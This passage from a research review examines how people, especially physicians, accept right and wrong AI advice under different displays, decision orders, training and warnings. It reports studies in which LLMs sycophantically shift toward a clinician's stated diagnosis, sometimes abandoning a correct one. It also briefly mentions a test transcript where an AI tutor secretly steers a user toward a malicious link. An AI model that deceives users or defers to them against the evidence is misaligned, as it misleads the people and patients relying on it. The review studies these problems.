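or 7.2 points, about as large as the difference itself. The true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from 21 points fewer wrong answers accepted to 7 points more. Even that range is probably too narrow, because it treats four judgements by one person as if they came from four people. An experiment would need roughly 730 judgements of wrong answers per group, from more than 180 people, to have a good chance of detecting a 7-point effect. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons. The effect of traces on right answers is about 2.2 standard errors, which makes it firmer than any effect on wrong answers in the table.

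### Why the false-trust rate can mislead

Palod and colleagues' main measure is the false-trust rate:

*false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted*

In the same symbols, with *p* as the AI's accuracy, this is

*(1 − p) × w ÷ [p × r + (1 − p) × w]*

The false-trust rate is the chance that an answer a reader has accepted is wrong. A doctor might well want to know it, but it poorly measures whether a display helps people reject wrong answers, because it also falls when they accept more right ones. People shown one-sided explanations accepted more wrong answers than those shown the answer alone (58.0% against 54.2%), yet their false-trust rate was lower (43.9% against 47.3%). The answer-only group had the highest rate of the five groups, although the paper's introduction reports that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust. Palod and colleagues acknowledge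 the answer-only figure in a footnote and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge.

The false-trust rate also depends on how often the AI is right. The trace group's rate was 41.9% with an AI that was right half the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the rate would fall to about 4% if the same people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, even though they would be no better at catching mistakes.

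### What the case against an answer contains

For each two-sided explanation, DeepSeek V3 wrote up to 250 words on why R1's answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be wrong. In the paper's example, R1 had evaluated an integral correctly. The case against its answer lists possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without showing that R1 made any of them. A reader who notices this may reasonably become more confident in the answer.

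A useful argument against a kidney stone diagnosis would mention the man's age, smoking and low blood pressure. But an LLM that ignored these facts when it chose the diagnosis may also leave them out of its objections. The emergency doctor would then read a text that looked balanced but never mentioned an aneurysm.

LLMs usually give one-sided explanations already, so a designer would want to know what happens when a two-sided explanation replaces one. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who read two-sided explanations accepted 11.1 points fewer wrong answers than those who read one-sided explanations, but also 6.3 points fewer right ones. If both effects were real and constant, the switch would change the accuracy of people's judgements by

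*(1 − p) × 11.1 − p × 6.3*

points. That is a gain if the AI is right less than about 64% of the time and a loss if it is right more often. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, accuracy would fall by 4.6 points, and accepting a wrong answer would have to do about five times as much harm as rejecting a right one for the switch to be worthwhile.

Two-sided explanations may also suit some readers better than others. Among people who thought they might solve a problem given time, 64.0% of judgements were correct with two-sided explanations and 47.4% with the answer alone. Among people who said they knew the answer immediately, 61.5% of judgements were correct with two-sided explanations and 80.0% with the answer alone. Perhaps the objections made people who were already right doubt themselves, though these percentages seem to come from a few dozen judgements at most.

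Readers' ratings are a poor guide to which form to choose. Readers rated 83.0% of one-sided explanations as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, compared with 72.4% of two-sided explanations and 56.5% of traces. But the one-sided explanations were written by a different model, not R1, and readers accepted wrong answers most often when shown them.

### Links to sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for sources than there is so far for two-sided explanations. In the experiment, 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They saw answers from a fictitious LLM called Theta, which was right half the time. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to three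 sources, or with both.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Even without an explanation, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right, so much of the 78.2% probably comes from people independently making the same mistakes as the AI.

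Sources without an explanation helped people reject wrong answers. Compared with the answer alone, acceptance of wrong answers fell by 10 percentage points and acceptance of right ones rose by 6.2, and the difference between the two effects was statistically significant. With an explanation instead of sources, people accepted more answers of both kinds. When Theta gave both, most of the benefit of sources disappeared, and people accepted 76.9% of wrong answers, close to the 78.2% they accepted with the answer alone. An explanation may make people feel they don't need to open the links.

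Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked found the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click and 19.5% for those who had no links. The people who clicked may have already been more careful, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the sources. They also spent about twice as long on each question, and still accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

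The links, which came from the AI search engine Perplexity AI, were unusually good. The researchers found that all were real and relevant and most seemed accurate, so participants who opened one could often find information that contradicted a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or irrelevant links might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

### Sources in the hands of physicians

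Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology experiment also had sources, but they often gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support the LLM's wrong one. They had to rate every cited passage before giving a final answer, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences, so ignoring the sources can't explain these changes.

Sources may have helped in one experiment and seemed to mislead in the other because their content differed. Kim and colleagues' links led to independent pages that could contradict Theta, but Llama 4 Scout had to base its answers on a few retrieved passages and cite the ones it used. If it misread a passage, it would cite that passage to support its mistake. Chanda and colleagues point out that a source can concern the right disease and the right drug without containing the evidence that settles the question, and that physicians did not reliably notice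 the difference.

The researchers used only questions for which the software rated the evidence it found as sufficient, which was 45.5% of their full set. In this respect, conditions were more favourable than in ordinary use, where doctors would also ask about cases for which the search finds little. Chanda and colleagues suggest that software should warn users when it has found too little evidence and should indicate whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject. They also propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with sources that support them, contradict them or only match their topic, to test whether apparent support causes physicians to defer.

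### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One was for the answer that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, 83.3% of those with a consistent one, and about 73% of those with no explanation. A visible contradiction therefore seems to have cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect without adding much protection against wrong answers. The contradictions occurred naturally in only three questions, and something else about those questions may have made people more doubtful.

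Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions in a rationale. This would not help in the case of the man with flank pain, because the rationale there contains only true and consistent statements.

### Two answers instead of one

An LLM can also indicate uncertainty by offering an alternative answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 122 questions on which GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, had low confidence. The questions included graduate-level science, reading comprehension and judging whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. Lay people answered them alone, after reading the model's two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each, or after the model had split the question into parts.

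| Accuracy | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two answers with explanations | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Question split into parts | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing the two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign of overreliance, but there would be a gap even if people weighed both options perfectly, because the right answer is always shown when the model is right and may not be when it is wrong. Better evidence of overreliance is that people adopted one of the model's suggestions 61.0% of the time when its main answer was wrong, though some of them would presumably have made the same mistake alone.

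People also tended to choose the first suggestion even when the second was correct. Similarly, radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment followed the first item in lists of differential diagnoses. The experiment with two suggestions had no group that saw only one, so it can't show whether giving two is safer.

Splitting the question into parts avoided the imbalance only because it produced no significant gain on either kind of question. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues suggest that people relied on the model less because they did not see its answers, but they describe a screen that showed the model's proposed answer beside each part. People had to answer only the parts where the model's confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total, and GPT-5-mini then combined everything into a final answer. Because the model made the final decision, the result is hard to apply to a doctor who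 makes the diagnosis herself.

Splitting a task into smaller questions can also leave out the one that matters. In one transcript, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the task into ten questions about gardening, such as how to remove weeds and keep cats away, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. An LLM that split the emergency doctor's case into questions about pain, blood in the urine and past stones would likewise leave out the aorta.

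### Confidence scores and hedged wording

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested ways of displaying an AI's confidence in its answers to difficult medical questions. The 192 participants, none of whom worked in medicine, each read eight answers with reasoning from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The other groups saw a score for the whole answer, scores for the separate arguments, or shading on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest.

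| Uncertainty display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| Separate arguments | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| Individual words | 88.6% | 57.3% |

None of the displays reduced acceptance of wrong answers. The paper gives slightly different percentages elsewhere, but the result is the same. People who saw the shaded words accepted 73.0% of answers overall, significantly more than the 67.4% accepted with no display.

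The display of separate arguments labelled each one as supporting or attacking the answer, so it also tested counter-arguments. It did not show the benefit that Palod and colleagues reported for two-sided explanations. People who saw the display searched the web for 24.7% of the questions, compared with 34.2% among people with no display. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display gave people enough information to judge the answer without looking elsewhere, but the people who saw it were no more accurate in their judgements.

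A confidence score can help only if it tends to be lower when the answer is wrong. LLMs are often confident in their mistakes, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select answers whose scores were informative. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues measured how often GPT-5-mini's right answers had higher confidence scores than its wrong ones. The figure was about 80% across a mixture of difficult questions, but about 50%, no better than chance, on tasks that involved spotting deception, so redesigning the display could not make the scores on those tasks useful.

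The evidence from people with medical training is thin. Khanna and colleagues concluded, on weak evidence, that percentages worsened the harm of rationales among medical students. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans. With uncertainty information, they rated their trust in the outlines at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 without it, and took 38.6 seconds per review instead of 45.2. These averages don't separate correct outlines from incorrect ones, so we can't tell whether the physicians also trusted the incorrect ones more and reviewed them faster.

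An LLM can also express doubt in words. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers, without improving their accuracy. In work that Villavicencio and colleagues cite, "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal phrase about uncertainty did. Hedging that makes people accept fewer answers, right and wrong alike, lowers accuracy when the AI is usually right. In a yes-or-no task with an AI that is right 90% of the time, a drop of 10 percentage points in the acceptance of both right and wrong answers would lower accuracy by 8 points. Hedging is therefore useful only if it appears mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. Blanchard and colleagues cite one encouraging result, in which explanations worded to match the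 model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between its perceived and actual accuracy. Removing a confident tone might also help readers notice errors, since Park and colleagues' participants reported fewer of them when the wording was confident.

### The displays compared

The figures below are changes in acceptance, in percentage points, except in the rows marked "accuracy". A good display would reduce acceptance of wrong advice without reducing acceptance of right advice.

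| Display and comparison | Right advice | Wrong advice | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace, against answer only | +14.6 | −0.2 | High-school graduates |
| Trace summary, against answer only | +5.6 | −3.2 | High-school graduates |
| One-sided explanation, against answer only | +13.6 | +3.8 | High-school graduates |
| Two-sided explanation, against answer only | +7.3 | −7.3 (within chance) | High-school graduates |
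| Explanation, against answer only | +11.0 | +4.6 | US adults |
| Accurate sources, against answer only | +6.2 | −10.0 | US adults |
| Explanation and sources, against answer only | +12.7 | −1.3 | US adults |
| Contradictory explanation, against consistent | Not tested | −13.6 | US adults |
| Source that seemed supportive, against none that did | +42.9 | +57.2 | Dermatology physicians (not randomised) |
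| Whole-answer uncertainty score, against none | −6.1 | +3.4 | Lay people, medical questions |
| Scored arguments for and against, against no scores | −0.7 | +0.2 | Lay people, medical questions |
| Shaded words, against none | +5.9 | +5.6 | Lay people, medical questions |
| Two answers with explanations, against no AI | +17.4 (accuracy) | +5.3 (accuracy, within chance) | Lay people |
| Question split into parts, against no AI | −7.7 (accuracy, within chance) | +1.2 (accuracy, within chance) | Lay people |

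## Whether deciding before seeing the AI reduces deference

A hospital could change when doctors see the rationale instead of changing the rationale itself. Suppose the emergency doctor writes "leaking aneurysm" in the notes before she consults the LLM. If the LLM's answer is "kidney stone", she has to work out which diagnosis fits a man of 68 with low blood pressure. If she reads "kidney stone" before forming a view, it may anchor her, and she may give the blood pressure little thought. Wrong advice seemed to anchor the doctors in Gaube and colleagues' X-ray experiment.

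A doctor's own diagnosis can anchor her too. If she holds it firmly, she is hard to sway, whether the advice is right or wrong, and writing it down may make her opinion firmer. In an exploratory analysis of 27 students solving visual puzzles, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's (odds ratio 0.58). The analysis controlled for whether each answer was right, so the result wasn't simply due to confident students being right more often.

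### Veterinary radiologists who decided first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists each check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An image model gave a confidence score for every finding and put a red flag beside those that scored at least 60%, but it gave no reasons. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags with the X-ray, and eight recorded their own findings before seeing them.

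Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start marked 71% of the flagged findings as present, compared with 65% among those who decided first. Much of the AI's influence seems to have come from the flag itself. The AI flagged findings that scored at least 60%, so those just above and just below the threshold differed little except for the flag. Among radiologists who saw the output from the start, the share who marked a finding as present rose from 20% just below the threshold to 48% just above it, compared with a rise from 25% to 40% among those who decided first. The order made almost no difference for findings that needed urgent care.

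Fogliato and colleagues also looked separately at findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the correct answers are most reliable.

| Accuracy | AI shown at once | Radiologist decides first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer seemed to help radiologists a little when the AI was wrong and hurt them a little when it was right, but there were so few radiologists that both differences could be due to chance. If the differences were real and constant, deciding first would raise accuracy only with an AI that was right less than about two-thirds of the time, and this AI was right on about 94% of all findings.

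The radiologists who decided first revised only 5% of the findings on which the AI disagreed with them. Since a finding is either present or absent, one side must be right in every disagreement. The radiologists' final answers matched the AI's on 89% of findings and were correct on 90%, which means that they rejected correct advice in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. They also found the AI less useful than the other group did, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

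*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports that physicians who received the AI's advice after making an initial diagnosis performed better than both those who received it with the clinical information and those who had no AI. In Xu and colleagues' skin experiment, however, the order made little difference to physicians' final accuracy.

### A trial with 70 physicians

All of those systems made their predictions without access to the clinician's opinion. An LLM often receives that opinion along with the case. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters. The researchers recruited 70 US physicians, 39 of them still in specialist training and nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 the researchers had customised with a long prompt.

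In the AI-first group, 27 physicians gave the case to GPT-4 at the start and used its analysis to write their answers. In the doctor-first group, 43 physicians answered using ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into GPT-4 and could revise them. GPT-4 offered five possible diagnoses and seven next steps. It also produced a table showing whether the doctor, the AI or both had proposed each diagnosis, with brief evidence for and against. The doctor-first group was meant to see this table straight after the AI's recommendations, but GPT-4 left it out in 10% of their cases. The AI-first group could choose to see it.

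| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary references | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups did significantly better than doctors without AI. The trial had no separate group without GPT-4, so the 75% is the doctor-first group's score before they consulted it. The three-point difference between the AI-first and doctor-first groups could be due to chance, with a confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of the doctor-first group to 7.6 in favour of the AI-first group. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored significantly better, by 8.9%.

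This doesn't show that seeing the AI first is safer, because Everett and colleagues planted no errors and did not report results separately for cases where GPT-4 was wrong. GPT-4 alone also outscored the doctors alone, so the AI-first group could have scored higher by following it more, including its mistakes. There is limited evidence of harm in the doctor-first group, where scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the physicians saw the AI's analysis.

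The trial also can't show what the table of agreements and disagreements contributed, because every physician had access to it. Everett and colleagues credit their customised system with the improvement, since an earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4. But about 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used a generative AI system, compared with 8% in the later one.

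### When the AI follows the doctor

GPT-4's analysis shifted towards the physician's answers even though the prompt told it to analyse the case before considering them. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group, comparing GPT-4's output with the initial diagnoses of physicians in the doctor-first group. GPT-4 listed all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases where it had received them and in 3% where it had not. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% and 24% of cases, respectively.

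As with the planted hints in medical exam questions, the AI can repeat the doctor's own suspicion back to her as if it were a second opinion. Here the table might even list "kidney stone" as both her diagnosis and the AI's.

In a follow-up study, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), Lopez, Everett and colleagues tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases. They gave each model a clinician's reasoning that omitted the correct diagnosis and told it to do its own analysis. On average, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often than when they saw the case alone. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed. The rate for GPT-5 without extended reasoning fell from 75.5% to 65.1%, but adding a sentence saying that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning eliminated this drop.

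Models that resist bad suggestions may also resist good ones. When a clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o gave up a correct one 97.0% of the time, while GPT-5 with extended reasoning did so only 6–7% of the time. But when GPT-5 was wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, it switched in only about 27% of cases. Doctors face much the same trade-off when they commit to an answer.

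For models that tend to agree with the user, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's list before entering any human reasoning. The doctor can still decide first if she writes down her own diagnosis, gives the LLM only the facts of the case, and then compares her diagnosis with the list. Everett and colleagues' trial did not test this arrangement.

### Advice on request or after a disagreement

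Software could also show advice only when people ask for it, or only when they disagree with the AI. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches with lay people in Germany, who judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI's answers were correct for 92.5% of the pairs.

In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer automatically for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the others. They asked for it 26.5% of the time, and their overall accuracy was about the same either way. They followed both right and wrong advice more often when they had asked for it, but the difference for wrong advice could have been due to chance. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people asked when they were unsure. If so, they would have had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. A doctor who turns to an LLM only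 when a case baffles her may be in the same position.

In another experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer but could ask for a score showing how similar it rated the faces. Those who asked were less likely to follow the AI, perhaps because they already doubted it. Having the option did not improve accuracy.

In the last experiment, 86 people decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, not significantly different from the 92.3% when they saw the advice and the faces together. The AI was wrong in 258 judgements under each arrangement, and the published figures allow a closer examination of these.

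| When the AI was wrong | Advice shown with the faces | Decide first, advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Made the AI's mistake after seeing its answer | 28.3% | 12.0% |
| Made the AI's mistake without seeing its answer | None | 25.6% |
| **Total wrong** | **28.3%** | **37.6%** |

Kokje and colleagues report that overreliance was lower when people decided first, at 12.0% rather than 28.3%. This comparison is misleading because the 28.3% includes people who would have made the same mistake alone, whereas such people in the decide-first group never saw the advice. In that group, about 25.6% of first answers matched the AI's mistake without its advice. Showing the advice with the faces therefore added only about three percentage points to these errors, while showing it after a disagreement added 12. In this experiment, deciding first seems to have made wrong advice more harmful,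 perhaps because a message that appears only when people disagree with the AI looks like a correction.

People were, however, more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right (59% of such disagreements) than when it was wrong (16%). The larger problem was the mistakes they shared with the AI, because these never produced a disagreement. If the emergency doctor and the LLM both wrongly diagnosed a kidney stone, a system of this kind would show her nothing.

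### Steps that force people to think

Deciding first is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means adding a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. Doctors already use such steps, including checklists, pauses to reconsider a diagnosis and requirements to rule out an alternative. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 online participants. For each pictured meal, participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI, which identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time, offered suggestions with explanations. Some participants saw these at once, while others first had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

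When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people who faced one of these steps accepted its choice 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the explanation immediately. People who faced a step found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who didn't. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so the steps prevented a little under half of the drop in accuracy.

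Overall accuracy was about the same with the steps (57%) as without them (56%). The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these figures imply that people who faced a step did about five points worse when the AI was right. The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first to a 30-second wait.

A more recent experiment suggests that it matters what people are asked to think about. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 online participants review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. Before giving their verdict, one group had to choose a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed. A second group had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or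 changed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group answered neither.

Participants who considered assumptions missed the fewest planted errors, and those who answered the what-if question missed the most. Only the difference between these two groups was significant. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the simple comparison doesn't show that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing.

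A regression in the paper gives the opposite result, with the assumptions group having less than half the control group's odds of an accurate verdict. This may be a coding mistake, because the regression reverses the raw results, both in the order of all four groups and in showing people as more accurate on the tasks with errors. If accuracy was coded backwards, the regression would favour the assumptions question over no question.

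Asking the doctor what the diagnosis assumes might help in the kidney stone case, because it directs attention to what the rationale leaves out. The doctor may then realise that nobody has ruled out an aneurysm. This is a guess, since neither the meal experiment nor the writing experiment included clinicians doing clinical work.

### Whether the step would last in a clinic

Deciding before seeing the AI took little extra time in these studies. Fogliato and colleagues found no increase among radiologists, who averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray in both groups. In Everett and colleagues' trial, cases took an average of 688 seconds in the doctor-first group and 631 in the AI-first group, a difference that was not statistically significant. After the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant. For a doctor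 who consulted an LLM about 20 patients a day, an extra 92 seconds per patient would add about half an hour a day.

Those six physicians were all in the doctor-first group and made up 14% of it. Some had pasted in the case without their own answers, even though the session was paid and a member of the research team was available to help. A doctor with patients waiting would have more reason to skip giving their own answers.

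Irritation may also be a problem. Buçinca and colleagues found that people rated the system as more complex when it included a forcing step, and that those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. In interviews by Ghosh and colleagues, one participant called the assumptions question "more annoying than helpful", and another complained that the what-if question interrupted their thinking. Participants in the main experiment rated answering both questions as most helpful, although it did not significantly reduce overreliance. A hospital that relies on satisfaction surveys could therefore choose a step that does little to reduce overreliance.

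Patients may prefer doctors to decide first. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reports that, in an experiment with written scenarios, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician formed an independent view before looking at its output. That benefit depends on the view being genuine, and a rushed doctor could type the first diagnosis that came to mind just to reach the AI's answer. None of these experiments followed clinicians long enough to see whether this happens.

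## What training, warnings and feedback achieve

A hospital could try to change how doctors judge AI advice instead of adding a step that a busy doctor may skip. It could teach doctors how LLMs work and fail, give them practice on cases with planted errors, put a warning on the screen, or show them how their patients fared.

Training, warnings and feedback might each make doctors better at spotting wrong advice, or might just make them more suspicious of all advice. If the AI is usually right, being more suspicious of all its advice makes doctors less accurate overall.

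### Teaching how LLMs fail

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial in Pakistan, where planted errors misled doctors who had all taken a course on LLMs. The result doesn't show whether the training helped, because untrained doctors might have done just as badly or much worse.

To find out, researchers would have to start with doctors who have had no training. They would randomly assign half of them to the course and the rest to an unrelated course of the same length. Everyone would then diagnose the same patients with AI advice, and each patient would come with right advice for some doctors and wrong advice for others. In a few cases the researchers would hide the advice, to see how often each group made the AI's mistakes unaided. The effect of the course on doctors' judgement would be

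*(r − w) among trained doctors − (r − w) among untrained doctors*

where *r* and *w* are again the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice. A course that only made doctors more suspicious would lower both rates equally and score zero. The trial would also have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in *w* from 40% to 30%, it would need about 350 judgements of wrong advice per group. With three wrong answers per doctor, that means at least 118 doctors in each group, and probably more, because one doctor's judgements tend to resemble each other.

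No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with doctors. The closest match is *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), which studied 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. The students were randomly assigned to read either a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it, or only the text's general introduction. They then saw ChatGPT's solutions to eight maths puzzles, four of which were wrong, and decided whether to use each solution.

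*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer course, a two-hour workshop in a French middle school. It compared 76 students who had attended with 40 who had not. Two days after the workshop, students solved six science problems with an LLM's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt that was either complete or too vague to produce a good answer.

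| | Untaught | Taught |
|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru: wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Puppart and Aru: right answers accepted | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Clerc and colleagues: vague prompts accepted | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Clerc and colleagues: complete prompts accepted | 79.2% | 74.4% |

The text on ChatGPT seems to have made students more suspicious of its answers, whether right or wrong. Only the fall in acceptance of right answers was statistically significant, and the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers narrowed from 25 points to 14.5. The sample was so small that the data are consistent with anything from a 27-point fall in acceptance of wrong answers to a 13-point rise. Students spent about four minutes on the text and did not report knowing significantly more about ChatGPT's limitations afterwards than the control group did. The software also removed ChatGPT's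 answer from the options once a student declined it, so a student who wanted to solve the puzzle first and then found that ChatGPT was right could no longer choose its answer.

Thinking for longer didn't clearly help these students tell right answers from wrong ones either. Those who took more time accepted fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Puppart and Aru cite a more encouraging earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel, in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance.

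The French workshop's effect looks more selective, since taught students mainly rejected the vague prompts, but the difference between its effects on vague and complete prompts was not significant. After accepting a vague prompt, taught students asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for untaught students, and they were better at judging whether the LLM's response was correct. Students in the workshop also evaluated an LLM's answers in small groups, which may have helped more than reading about its faults would have. However, Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random, and left out 27 students who attended the workshop but missed the test. Rejecting a badly worded question is also easier than rejecting a well-argued wrong diagnosis.

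Teaching can also affect whether people consult an LLM. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested a short animation and a set of images on Australian adults without a university education. Both made people less inclined to ask ChatGPT riskier health questions but did not change their plans to ask safer ones. The trial measured intentions, so it doesn't show how participants would have responded to a wrong answer.

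### Practising on planted errors

In the classic experiments on practice, engineering students in Berlin looked after the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and gave a diagnosis, which the students could check by clicking to see tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an earlier experiment in which some trainees encountered false diagnoses and others were only told that failures might occur. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. The 2008 experiment tested whether practice with one kind of failure protects against another. All 24 students were told that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, half of them also experienced two faults for which the aid raised no alarm.

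In the test that followed, 18% of the students with this practice overlooked the first fault that the aid missed, compared with 80% of those who had only heard the warning. For the second missed fault, the figures were 18% and 22%, so the second group seems to have learned about as much from one real failure as the first had from training. But when the aid named the wrong cause, 74% of students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Doctors who practise on an LLM's invented facts might likewise still overlook its omissions, such as the missing blood pressure in the kidney stone case.

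In *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an aid gave 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the end of a session. Half of them had already encountered one at the start. Of those 44, two (4.5%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine (20.4%) of the other 44. Whether the aid had given five or 20 right diagnoses before the final one made no significant difference. A review from the same year, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Encountering an early wrong diagnosis did not eliminate the error in this experiment either, but the reduction is useful.

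Practice probably reduced acceptance of wrong diagnoses in particular, although Reichenbach and colleagues don't report how often students rejected right ones. In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify right diagnoses, compared with 92.0% among the others. A complete check in this simulation shows whether a diagnosis is right, but doctors rarely have such a conclusive test. Even in the simulation, five of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading that contradicted it.

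Medical schools have begun to try something similar. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot with 185 second-year medical students who had not started their clinical rotations. The students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, and then revised their ranking with the help of a chatbot. Accuracy rose for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did those whose accuracy stayed the same. They seem to have known that the AI had changed their minds without knowing whether it had made their answers more accurate.

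The pilot compared students before and after they used the chatbot and had no untrained control group, so it measured the chatbot's effect but not the lecture's. Hayden and colleagues do not describe planting any errors. The weakest students gained the most, but people who do badly on a first attempt tend to improve on a second one anyway. Hayden and colleagues recommend a discussion with teachers after the case. This might show students which of their changes were mistakes.

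### General warnings and specific ones

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a familiar and easily added warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", on 186 fourth-year medical students. For each of three cases, students chose between two diagnoses, then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that explained why the other diagnosis was correct. Only one of two randomly assigned groups saw the warning.

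Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The paper's title is more definite than this evidence justifies, because the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59. The warning could therefore have cut the rate of changes to as low as about 8% or raised it to as high as about 32%.

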